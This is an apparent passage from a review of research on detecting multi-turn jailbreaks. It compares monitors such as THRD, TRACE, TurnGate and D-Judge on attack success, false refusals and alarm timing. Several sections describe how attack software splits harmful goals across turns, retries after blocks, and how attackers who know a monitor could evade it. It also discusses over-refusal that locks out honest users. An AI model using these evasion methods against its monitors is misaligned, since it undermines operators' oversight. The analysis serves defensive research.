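To find out what each part contributed, the team removed parts and ran X-Teaming against Llama again.

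| Version of the defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Complete | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without response evaluator | 17.1% |
| Without turn assessor | 25.4% |
| Without history analyser | 26.1% |
| Without history analyser and response evaluator | 33.3% |

The turn assessor alone cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 33.3%. Adding the history analyser lowered it to 17.1%, and adding the response evaluator as well lowered it to 1.6%. These figures don't establish how much reading the history helps, because the test, like the CUSUM comparison in the previous section, lacks the false-positive rate of each version. If the team kept the thresholds fixed, which seems likely, adding either verdict could only raise the score and lead to more refusals, so even a check that raised scores at random would have appeared useful.

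The order of the turns contributed little. When the team shuffled the history before the analyser read it, the success rate of Tempest rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. Part of these differences may be chance, because the success rate against the unshuffled defence varied by about 0.2 percentage points between experiments with the same attacks and goals. The team also tried six other versions of the formula, and all kept the success rate below 2%.

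*Cognitive Firewall* criticizes this defence and similar ones for reducing a whole conversation to a single score. The choice of formula for that score made little difference, so more information may be lost earlier, when the history analyser reduces the conversation to one of two labels.

The largest gap in the evidence is the false-positive rate over a whole conversation. The team measured wrong refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless single prompts that sound dangerous. With the defence, Qwen wrongly refused 12.4% of the prompts and Llama 18.8%, both 2.8 percentage points more than without it. Most of the errors occurred because the turn assessor reacted to words such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. A single prompt has no history, so this test does not cover the history verdict, the penalty or the permanent refusal.

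Those parts are the most likely to hurt honest users. If each harmless but sensitive question had an independent 3% chance of triggering a refusal, 26% of users who asked ten such questions would be locked out of their conversation. The penalty's stated purpose is to catch rising risk, but the published condition, *F*ᵢ₋₂ ≤ *F*ᵢ₋₁ ≤ *F*ᵢ, also holds when the score stays the same. A conversation with a risk of 1 at every turn would therefore receive the penalty from turn 3.

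### Encoding messages separately and then relating them

Hu and colleagues trained a detector for the task instead of prompting a general model. An encoder with 278 million parameters first turns each message into a set of vectors, one for each token and one for the whole message. A smaller, four-layer network then builds a representation of the conversation using attention, which lets a model weight parts of its input differently. One form of attention relates the messages to one another, and the other uses individual tokens from any message. The detector outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

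The design takes less compute than rereading the transcript with a large model. The encoder handles messages separately, so an operator can store its results and encode only the new message at each turn. To save more compute, the detector reads at most 256 tokens of each message and only the last 24 messages, or about twelve exchanges. It therefore misses harmful text near the end of a long reply and in the opening of a long conversation.

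It had an F1 of 93.94%, compared with 86.91% for Claude Opus 4.7, and about half the false-positive rate (2.8% against 5.8%). The F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would be only about 6% on a service where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack.

One experiment with this detector compared reading messages jointly with averaging their scores. The team replaced the four-layer network with a linear classifier applied to the average of the message vectors, keeping the same type of encoder. This is equivalent to averaging message scores, because a linear classifier gives the same result whether it scores an average or averages the scores. Recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, so joint reading was clearly better than averaging. Its advantage over taking the highest score might be smaller.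 The team built about 1,200 of the 5,856 attacks by placing one harmful message late in a harmless conversation or ending a harmless discussion with a harmful request, and averaging is poor at detecting such cases.

The two forms of attention also contributed differently. With only attention between messages, the detector had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 5.1%. Using only attention to individual tokens instead lowered the false-positive rate to 3.0%, but recall fell to 78.3%. Relations between messages seem to reveal most of the attacks, while the wording helps the detector recognize harmless conversations that develop like attacks.

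These results may overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere, because the harmful and harmless conversations came largely from different sources. The team generated about 55% of the attacks for the test, but only about 15% of the harmless conversations. It also generated training attacks with similar strategies, so the detector could have learned the style of the generated text. It removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or a first or last user message with the training data, but this removes copied text, not a shared style. Claude was not trained on such attacks, so the comparison favours the detector.

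Conversation length may also have helped. The test includes about 1,100 attacks written to be long, compared with 278 such harmless conversations. Some of the real harmless conversations are also long, up to 86 messages, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The overall score is also weak evidence of how well the detector handles users who keep asking after a refusal. The training data include 4,657 such conversations, but none of the test's fourteen attack sources is devoted to them, though some probably include them. The team also added 390 short, harmless conversations with polite follow-ups to the test, because a detector can mistake a user who says thanks for one who keeps asking after a refusal.

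### A running memory

Albrethsen and colleagues at the security company Highflame built a detector that doesn't reread earlier messages. It turns each new user message into a vector and uses it to update a fixed-size memory of the conversation. A classifier then scores the memory and the new message together. As the paper describes it, the detector reads only the user's messages, so it would miss harm that appears only in the model's replies.

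The update rule resembles the fading sum of the previous section. If *m*ₜ is the memory after turn *t*, *c*ₜ is the proposed new content and *z*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1, then

*m*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *m*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *c*ₜ.

The network calculates a separate *z* for each of the memory's 2,048 coordinates from the message and the memory, so it can learn to keep one early fact for many turns while the rest fades. If *z* were fixed at 0.2, the memory would keep 80% of its old content at every turn, like the fading sum in the earlier example. The proposed content also depends on what is already in the memory, so the detector can in principle respond to a combination of messages.

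The monitor took 19 milliseconds per turn and needed only 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. The paper's table gives 125 milliseconds for Granite Guardian on the same hardware, but its discussion gives 1,430, so it is uncertain how much faster the monitor is.

In a test with 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, the detector reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best guard models. It caught 83% of the attacks, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. The attacks had a median length of 7 turns and the harmless conversations 4, so a monitor had more chances to raise an alarm in an attack. The two groups again came mostly from different collections, and a quarter of the harmless conversations were examples of calling software functions, which hardly resemble an attack. A detector could therefore also have done well partly by recognizing which collection a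 conversation came from.

### Judging before the conversation is over

A label for a finished conversation doesn't show when a monitor could have raised the alarm. Two detectors could have the same recall and F1, each catching 92 of 100 finished attacks, but differ in how early they raise the alarm. One might raise its first alarm before the harm-enabling turn in 80 of the attacks, early enough to prevent much of the harm. The other might respond only to harmful text the model has already written, so that every alarm comes after that turn, too late to prevent much.

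Hu and colleagues' detector reads each conversation up to the last user message, without the reply to it, so it could stop a harmful final reply. But when a conversation counts as a jailbreak because of an earlier reply, the detector's input already contains the harm it should have prevented. The team did not test the detector on shortened conversations.

An operator who ran the monitor after every turn would also get more false alarms, as with the turn-by-turn monitors in the previous section. Ten readings with a false-positive rate of 2.8% each would flag about 25% of harmless conversations at least once if their errors were independent. Successive readings share most of their text, so the true figure is probably well below that.

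Albrethsen and colleagues report that their detector needed 4.24 turns on average to detect an attack, but that average can cover only the attacks it caught. Qwen3Guard had a lower average, 3.12 turns, because it caught only 36% of the attacks, probably the most obvious ones. Neither average measures whether the detectors caught attacks in time, because the team did not label the turn at which each attack became dangerous.

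*THRD* was tested while the attacks were still in progress. Against X-Teaming, which had up to seven turns, the defence first refused at these points:

| Turn of the first alarm | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

Together with the low success rates, this is good evidence that most alarms came in time. The team concludes that a defence needs to follow the conversation, because more than 70% of the attacks got past turn 1. The data don't establish this, because the second message of an attack may look harmful by itself, in which case a check on single messages would also catch it at turn 2. A better test would count how many of these alarms disappear when the defence cannot see the earlier messages.

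*TRACE* trains the model under attack to judge the unfinished conversation itself before each reply, so it refuses when it detects harmful intent, where a separate monitor would raise an alarm. The training uses conversations cut off at each user message, with the turn-by-turn labels described earlier. The model first lists signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a task split into parts, and then weighs the innocent and hostile readings.

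In attacks, the model answered normally in 97% of cases at turn 1 and declined in 76% at turn 7. The 76% covers only conversations still running at turn 7. Attacks usually stop once they succeed, so these are mostly conversations in which the model had resisted so far, and 76% is not the share of attacks caught by turn 7.

The model almost never found signs of manipulation in harmless conversations. The team takes this as confirmation that the model responds to manipulation and not to sensitive topics, but the result cannot support that claim if those conversations resembled the 2,400 ordinary ones in the training data, which avoided sensitive topics. Better evidence is that the model fully complied with 93.0% and 93.6% of the prompts in two harmless but sensitive sets, almost the same as before training. Those are single prompts, so the rate of wrong refusals in long, honest conversations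 about sensitive topics is as uncertain here as for *THRD*.

Monitors can also flag conversations too early. In the agent tests by Pramod and colleagues, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the split goals with false positives capped at 10%, but they earned only 14 to 50% of the credit for timing, mainly because of early flags.

Judging finished conversations is still useful. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies hateful picture stories that users create over several turns, with each picture looking innocent. It recommends a monitor for the service where the user makes the story and a separate detector for sites where the finished story circulates. Only the finished story is available to those sites, not the conversation. An operator can also use a detector for finished conversations to find accounts that need closer review.

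### Attackers who know about the monitor

The attack software used to test *THRD* and *TRACE* adapted its messages to the model's replies, but it was not designed to defeat these defences. An attacker who studies a defence could do better. *THRD* warns of attacks tuned to its prompts or scoring, and *TRACE* warns of attackers who avoid the listed signs of manipulation or try to influence the model's written reasoning.

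Testing a defence on unfamiliar attacks partly checks whether it has only memorized its training examples. *TRACE* trained its model on five kinds of attack and tested it on those and two new ones. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 80.8% to 20.0% on one new kind and from 48.3% to 19.2% on the other. It did worse on these than on most of the familiar kinds, but it had clearly learned more than its training examples.

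Other defences in the same test were less consistent. A filter that tracks how a conversation's vectors change from turn to turn let only 7.5% of one kind of attack succeed, but 85.8% of X-Teaming attacks. An operator who had tested it only on the first kind would have missed this weakness.

*TRACE* also estimates how much more effort an attacker needs. It divides the average number of tries per harmful goal by the success rate and compares the result with that for the undefended model. The result was 3 to 122 times higher with the defense, depending on the attack. The highest figure is the least reliable because it comes from an attack that succeeded for only two of 120 goals (1.7%), and one more success would have reduced the figure by about a third. The estimate also assumes that the attacker starts from nothing each time. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it for other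 goals, so the effort of finding it then matters much less.

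## Blocking at the turn where the reply would enable harm

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen and colleagues trained a monitor called TurnGate to block at the turn whose reply would complete the harm. TurnGate runs after the model has written a reply and before the user sees it. It reads the conversation so far and the new reply, then passes or blocks the reply.

### What counts as enough

At turn *t*, TurnGate receives *x*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *r*ₜ), where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the earlier conversation, *q*ₜ is the user's new message and *r*ₜ is the reply the model proposes to send. For a harmful goal *g*, Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) equals 1 if all this together would be enough to achieve the goal, and 0 if it would not. The harm-enabling turn is

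*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1},

or infinity if no reply completes the goal.

At turn 6 of the bank example, Suff stays at 0 if the model's proposed reply is a list of typical features and becomes 1 if it is a finished notice, even though the history and question are the same. A model can also include a dangerous detail in its reply to a vague question.

The definition also depends on the user's goal, which TurnGate has to infer from the conversation. If the leaflet writer had wanted the same sample notice only to print as a warning, the transcript would be identical, but *t*\* would be infinity instead of 6.

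### Rewards and penalties

The monitor blocks the reply at the first-alarm turn, η. Each conversation's score depends on how η compares with *t*\*, and the monitor is trained to maximize the expected score, *J*. The last column applies the rule to the bank example with every weight set to 1, a value made up for the example.

| Outcome | Score | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversation, never blocked | +*u*₁ | Leaflet writer undisturbed: +1 |
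| Harmless conversation, blocked | −*c*₁ | Leaflet writer blocked: −1 |
| Attack blocked at the exact turn (η = *t*\*) | +*u*₂ | Block at turn 6: +1 |
| Attack blocked early (η < *t*\*) | −*c*₂(1 − φ) | Block at turn 5: −0.17; at turn 2: −0.67 |
| Attack missed (η > *t*\*) | −*c*₃ | User receives the notice: −1 |

The term φ reduces the penalty for an early block that comes close to the right turn. The table uses the linear rule φ = η/*t*\*. The project page, *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares this rule with two alternatives, using the example of a block at turn 2 when *t*\* is 4. The linear rule gives this block a credit of 0.5, a squared version 0.25, and a strict version 0.

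With these weights, the monitor should wait at turn 5, where the two bank conversations are still identical. If the two kinds of user are equally common, blocking both gives an average score of −0.58. Waiting gives +1 if the monitor catches the notice at turn 6 and 0 if it doesn't. An operator more worried about a miss could raise *c*₃. If *c*₃ is above about 2.2, blocking both users at turn 5 scores better than waiting and missing the notice.

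### Conversations from 800 goals

Shen and colleagues built their data from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They kept 200 harmful and 200 harmless goals for each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then used software to pursue each goal in 20 separate conversations of at least two turns, which produced 8,000 attacks and 8,000 hard negatives. They split the data by goal into training, validation and test sets, so TurnGate was never tested on a goal it had trained on.

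Every attack in the data reaches its goal and ends at *t*\*. Every conversation with a harmless goal has *t*\* = ∞, whatever the model reveals in it. One published hard negative discusses the sociology of drug trafficking, and its third question is about gaps in border enforcement. Three other monitors each blocked that conversation at a different turn. All three blocks count as errors because the software started from a harmless goal, but a reviewer who saw only the transcript might hesitate at the third question.

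TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to reproduce the correct decision at each turn, which is to block at *t*\* and pass at every other turn. Most turns call for a pass, so a model can do well by rarely blocking. The team therefore weighted each turn in proportion to the size of its reward or penalty.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations. Each decision is credited with its own reward plus a share of the next turn's credit, *A*ₜ = *R*ₜ + γλ*A*ₜ₊₁, where *R*ₜ is the normalized reward at turn *t* and γλ is a discount factor. A pass at turn 5 of the bank conversation therefore gets some credit for the correct block at turn 6. A further penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its first-stage version.

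### Results on recorded conversations

The test set contains about 1,200 attacks and 1,200 hard negatives. An attack counts as missed if the monitor has not blocked it by the harm-enabling turn.

| Monitor | Exact turn | Early | Missed | Hard negatives blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after the first stage only | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
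| Qwen3-4B, all turns weighted equally | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without turn labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, user's questions only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, questions and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, but half of those blocks came early. The published scores imply that the early blocks were about two turns too soon on average, typically around turn 2 of 4. Reinforcement learning mainly made the monitor better at recognizing attacks, since it stopped far more of them while blocking almost the same share of harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate timing, but about two thirds of the increase in stopped attacks came from early blocks and only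 one third from blocks at the exact turn.

Turn labels helped only when the team gave the rare blocking turns more weight. When all turns had equal weight, the model trained with turn labels scored lower on the paper's summary measure than the one trained without them (0.36 against 0.57), because it missed nearly three quarters of the attacks. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that training without turn labels does worse than turn-level training "across the board".

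Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.2% of the attacks and 0.2% of the hard negatives, so its few blocks did not distinguish between the two. The sequential monitor on GPT-5.2, which judges the user's questions together but never reads the replies, caught many more attacks but also blocked more than a third of the harmless users.

These comparisons do not show how much reading the replies helps. When GPT-5.2 also saw the replies, it blocked 21.3% of the attacks and 17.4% of the hard negatives, which is barely better than blocking at random. But its instructions also changed. The sequential monitor was told to judge whether the questions together served a malicious aim, while the version with replies was told to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. A direct test would train TurnGate once with the replies and once without them, but the published comparison does not include one.

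The margins of error are also wider than they would be for 1,200 independent attacks, because the attacks pursue only 60 goals. The margin for the 41.4% is somewhere between about 3 percentage points, which assumes all conversations were independent, and about 12, which assumes every conversation on a goal ended the same way. TurnGate also had an advantage because it was trained on attacks from the same software that produced the test.

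### An attacker who can try again

In a live test, the attack software responded to each block by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another route. It succeeded on 26% of goals when allowed five tries per goal, the fewest tested, and on just under 68% when allowed 25, the most tested. With 25 tries, it succeeded on about 77% of goals against a prompted monitor that first states the user's intention and then judges it. Qwen3Guard did little better than no defence.

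Repetition alone could explain the rise from 26% to 68%. If each group of five tries had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of five groups would succeed for 78% of goals (1 − 0.74⁵). The actual figure is lower, probably because some goals are harder than others. TurnGate's protection therefore depends heavily on how many tries the operator allows. If the operator suspended an account after a few blocks, the success rate would be closer to 26%, provided the attacker could not open another account.

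### Unfamiliar subjects

The team trained TurnGate on one field and tested it on the other to see whether it had learned more than the vocabulary of its training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exact turn | Early | Missed | Hard negatives blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 39.9% | 39.3% | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 26.9% | 22.8% | 50.3% | 13.7% |
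| Chemistry | Chemistry | 42.0% | 46.3% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 32.8% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 26.1% |

Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but the share of missed attacks rose by about 29 percentage points in both directions. In chemistry, the share of blocked hard negatives also rose tenfold. TurnGate still had the best summary score of the monitors in this comparison, so some of what it learned carries over. But an operator who expects attacks in a field should still train the monitor on examples from that field.

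The monitors trained and tested on a single field blocked far fewer hard negatives than the combined monitor, which blocked 16.6%. This difference may not mean that specialized monitors are better, because the tests seem to use different conversations. The prompted monitor that judges intentions, running on GPT-5.2, blocked 24.8% of the hard negatives in the main test but only 19.2% and 10.6% in the two fields. If the main test combined the same conversations, its rate would fall between those two, so the hard negatives in the test by field were probably easier.

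The live tests on other collections of harmful goals were also mixed. TurnGate lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories, and the project page lists reductions of up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that did not improve. The paper attributes the two failures to how much these categories differ from the training data, but half of that data is about cybersecurity. A literature search found no independent tests of TurnGate.

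### Who decides that the information is sufficient

All the timing results depend on *t*\*, a label that a language model assigned by comparing the assistant's reply with the harmful goal and giving it one of four grades, from refusal to full success. The published instructions for the judging model include the goal and the reply but not the earlier conversation, although the definition of *t*\* includes that conversation.

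The difference matters most when the goal is split across several replies. If the last piece looks harmless alone, a judge that reads only the last reply may not recognize that the user now has everything needed for the goal. The software would then continue until a single reply achieved the goal, or end the attempt as a failure. Attacks in which no single reply is dangerous may therefore be rare in the data, even though a monitor needs the history most in those cases.

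The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash recheck each label against the accumulated conversation and confirm that the conversation one turn earlier was still insufficient. Later turns cannot take back information already delivered, so if the conversation is insufficient at turn *t*\* − 1, it is also insufficient at every earlier turn. This check can correct a label that comes too late, but it cannot restore attacks that the first judge did not label as successful.

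Other studies give reason to doubt such judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automatic judges with the majority view of human reviewers on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task flagged 97% of the harmful replies, while three general-purpose language models flagged between 6% and 65%. Those three were small and are now old, so GPT-5.2 or Gemini would probably do better.

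*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many judges come close to guessing when they grade replies from unfamiliar models or attacks. Averages across several judges did not clearly match human ratings either, so a second model's check is less reassuring. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are less reliable on subjective criteria than on explicit harm such as violence. Whether information is "sufficient" is a subjective criterion.

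Two replies with the same content can also receive different labels, because wording affects the grade. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a scale almost identical to the one behind TurnGate's labels, using a model trained to reword replies to sound more harmful without changing their meaning. With GPT-4o as the judge, 54% of the rewordings passed an automatic check of meaning and received a higher grade. With GPT-5.4, 45% did. Ordinary variation in wording should matter less, because the rewording model had learned to raise grades.

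A wrong label affects both training and testing. If the judge overlooks the usable notice at turn 6 of the bank conversation and marks turn 7, training rewards the monitor for letting the notice through, and the test counts a correct block at turn 6 as too early. If the judge marks turn 5, the recorded conversation ends there, so the monitor never trains on the dangerous reply. A high test score therefore means the monitor agrees with the judge, whether or not the judge is right. If the judge picked the true turn in only 80% of attacks, a perfect monitor would score 80% for exact blocks.

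Even careful human reviewers could disagree about which turn is *t*\*, because a chemist needs less help than a beginner. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that *t*\* varies with the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge, and they describe the labels as estimates. An operator could therefore give more weight to the share of attacks stopped in time than to the share stopped at the exact turn, because the latter depends more on the precise label.

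When a model can act, the deadline for blocking is easier to identify. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels three steps in an agent's work: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. For example, an email can be stopped only before the agent sends it. Identifying the first sign still takes judgement. A block anywhere between the first sign and the last chance to prevent harm counts as justified. The labels of Pramod and colleagues also allow such a range, which had a median length of 10 messages for split goals. This leaves more room for disagreement about the exact turn.

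### Refusing, generalizing or asking

TurnGate can only pass or block, so an operator still has to decide what a blocked user sees. The simplest choice is an open refusal, which withholds the dangerous content and lets an honest user know that the service will not help. However, an attacker also learns from it that the previous reply was acceptable and this one was not. If requests came in 16 levels of detail, an attacker would need only four clear yes-or-no answers to find the level at which the monitor starts to block. The attack software in the live test used blocks in a similar way when it switched routes.

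A more general answer reveals less about the limit. At turn 6 of the bank conversation, general advice on training staff would leave out the notice but still help an honest user. But the operator would have to run the monitor again on the new reply, because a model asked to be less specific may still include the detail that would enable harm. This approach is also less open, because users can't object if they don't know that the service is holding something back. Shen and colleagues recommend transparency and a way to appeal.

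One way to get a general answer is to warn the model and let it write a new reply. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested guard models this way, with a flag adding a warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate model to alert the main one to hidden intent, and reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success with little loss of general ability. The weakness of this approach is that the model under attack still makes the final decision. It suits cases where that model would have refused if it had recognized the danger, and the operator can still block the second reply if it is also harmful.

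The service can also ask the user what the information is for. Gu and colleagues included this option in their agent monitor's training, with the following scores.

| Stage of the agent's work | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, rule not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Step that breaks the rule | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
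| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

These scores favour stopping as soon as the risk is visible, whereas TurnGate's training would penalize the same stop as premature. The scores also favour asking the user a question while there is still time for an answer, but the monitor's run ends when it asks, so the tests don't show whether the answers would have helped. Questions are more promising for agents, where the danger often comes from a mistake or a planted instruction that an honest user can clear up. But an attacker in a chat can lie, as the user in the bank example did by claiming that the notice was for training.

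### Rewriting replies to mislead attack software

Gong and colleagues instead alter the reply to mislead attack software. Much of this software uses a judge model to score each reply for progress toward the harmful goal. If the score rises, the software moves on to its next step. If not, it tries a revised message. Once the score reaches the maximum, it stops and records a success. Their defence, also called D-Judge, rewrites every reply to sound more harmful without changing its meaning. The attacker's judge then gives harmless replies high scores, and the software either stops too soon or builds on a reply that made no progress toward the goal.

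The team tested D-Judge against five kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful goals. D-Judge reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best of the other defences, Qwen3Guard, reduced it to 40.4%. The team judged success from the original reply at the point where the attack ended, to avoid being misled by its own rewriting.

Part of this effect depends on when the attack software stops. The success rate of X-Teaming, the most successful attack against D-Judge, fell from 73.0% to 17.0%, but it was 30.8% when the software could continue after a maximum score. An attacker can also recover much of the loss by using a better judge. With one grading scale, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the attacker used GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

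D-Judge gives little protection against a person who reads the replies and can tell whether they are useful. It removes no dangerous information, so a harmful reply remains harmful after rewriting. In the bank example, D-Judge can keep attack software from reaching turn 6, but it would deliver the fake notice to anyone who got there. An operator cannot use it as the response to TurnGate's alarm, because at that turn the harmful content has to be removed from the reply. Gong and colleagues also expect it to fail against attackers who prepare their messages on another model without refining them against the defended model.

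Honest users receive the rewritten text too. In one published example, a neutral description of how people share copyrighted files illegally became a set of commands to do so, and Llama Guard's estimate that the text was unsafe rose from 0.47 to nearly 1. The rewriter is also instructed to remove warnings and cautious wording. A company could hardly send such text to someone who asked an innocent question about copyright. The automatic check of meaning does not prevent this. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 90% of the rewrites it accepted, but they judged only whether the text gave the same amount of usable information, not whether it now encouraged a crime.

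Performance in ordinary use fell only slightly on standard tests. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and accuracy in following instructions hardly changed. An AI judge grades MT-Bench, so the rewriting may have affected the grades as well as the quality of the replies. Rewriting would also add about three seconds to a 400-token answer, at 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 attempts per reply.

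Gong and colleagues also trained a version that makes replies sound less harmful. Against it, X-Teaming succeeded 34.8% of the time, twice the rate against the main version but less than half the rate without a defence. This version would be easier to justify to honest users, but it could hide dangerous content from the operator's own monitor, just as the main version could cause that monitor to raise false alarms. With either version, the operator should run the monitor on the original replies and keep them as the history for later turns.

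The best response at the alarm turn is still unknown, because the studies of chat models described here use different monitors and different attacks. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, shows why a fair comparison has to keep the monitor fixed and change only the response. Changing what the robot did after the same alarm could improve the outcome. But in the study's two main conditions, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening, even though most had passed the usual tests of detection and timing. A similar experiment for a chat service would test an open refusal, a general answer and a reply from a warned model on the same alarms, then count how many attackers still reached their goal and how many honest users got the help they needed.

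## Alarms that come too early and what they cost

An operator can lower a monitor's threshold to catch more attacks, but this can only move the first alarm in a conversation earlier. Suppose a monitor gives the messages of an attack scores of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 9, and nothing harmful happens before the fourth message. The alarm comes at message 4 with a threshold of 8, but at message 3 with a threshold of 5, before there is any harm to stop. Recall is the same for both thresholds because it depends only on whether the monitor raised an alarm.

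### A window for the alarm

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark that also scores the timing of alarms. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In 1,164 of them, the user splits a harmful goal into parts, and half of these also contain unrelated harmless requests. The rest are 583 harmless tasks, 1,644 conversations in which the agent refuses, and 2,828 in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction.

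Each harmful transcript has a harm window, *W* = [*E*, *O*]. It opens at *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at *O*, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In the password theft described earlier, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68, where it sends the stolen data. Drafting the email doesn't open the window, because an unsent draft doesn't harm anyone.

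A monitor gets one point if its first alarm falls inside the window and none otherwise. It may flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. This scoring suits a monitor that ends the agent's run at the first alarm. It is harsher on a monitor that only alerts a reviewer, because if the first alarm comes too early, a second one inside the window scores nothing.

### High recall and poor timing

The table shows four monitors on the split goals, all running on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In the fourth monitor, one call to the model picks out suspicious quotations from the history, and a second call rates them without seeing the rest of the history.

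| What the monitor reads and rates | Recall | First alarm in window | In window or up to four messages before | In window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | 43.8% | 3.8% |
| Current message, agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Full history, agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 21.4% |
| Quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 37.8% |

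The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, and no more than 3% of attacks triggered a late one. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as well timed raised the share of well-timed alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five monitors with reported figures.

The monitor that rates intent also scores the user's messages, so it often raises the alarm one message early, at the harmful request, just before the agent agrees to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its share rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the 43.3% for the monitor that rates actions. Most of the difference between the two monitors therefore comes from which messages can trigger an alarm. An operator would be unlikely to object to an alarm at a request the agent was about to carry out.

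The second and third columns of percentages also use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance. For the last column, the team set each threshold on 58 separate harmless transcripts. The monitor that rates actions with the full history did worse there than the one given only the current message. With so few transcripts, its threshold was too low, and it flagged 13% of harmless tasks instead of 10%. But it still did worse when the team averaged over 500 random choices of transcripts, at 26.0% against 32.7%. The full history helped this monitor catch far more attacks but didn't reliably improve the timing of its alarms.

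Alarms were much easier to time with planted instructions. In those cases, the monitor that rates actions with the full history raised 94.9% of its first alarms within the window, although a typical window was only two messages long. The agent acts on the instruction as soon as it reads it, so no suspicious preparation sets off an early alarm, whereas the preparation in a split goal can last for dozens of messages.

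These shares are rough, because models produced both the transcripts and the labels. Gemma 4 wrote every reply and tool result. It was given the attacker's goal, and its replies sometimes showed the agent pursuing that goal before the user had asked. Claude Opus 5 then labelled the message at which each window opens. It labelled 105 of the 1,164 attacks as having no concretely harmful action, and the team left those out of the timing results. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the transcripts independently, it picked the same message in 27. These mismatches matter because a difference of one or two messages can turn a well-timed alarm into an early one.

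### Preparation or harm

Pramod and colleagues looked at what set off 21 early alarms. Eighteen came during preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, searching for a target's login details or collecting information about a private person. Two came at steps that were already harmful, so the alarms were right and the labels marked the harm too late. Only one came for no apparent reason, while the agent was reading the user's own mailbox.

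A cautious provider may want these early alarms. Someone who has an agent draft a phishing email and then look for employees' addresses has already given considerable evidence of harmful intent, and it is safer to stop them before the email goes out than as it is being sent. DecomposedHarm, the collection from which the team took its split goals, gives a monitor full credit for an alarm on the first request, even though the same alarm can count as a failure in the team's test.

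Honest people do this kind of preparation too. A company that trains its staff to recognize phishing has to draft fake phishing emails, and a reporter may collect public information about a private person. If the provider suspends them at this stage, it punishes people who have received nothing harmful. It also has little evidence to show them if they appeal.

The harm done by an early alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Closer monitoring has almost no effect on an honest user, so an operator can start it early. Suspension does an honest user much more harm, which is a reason to wait for an action that is harmful in itself. An operator could use a low threshold for monitoring and a high one for suspension. One result suggests that the high threshold would also improve the timing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the agent's actions in a quarter of the transcripts at the strictest possible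 threshold, it caught only 55% of the attacks, but about four in five of its alarms fell in the window.

### Alarms when the model refuses

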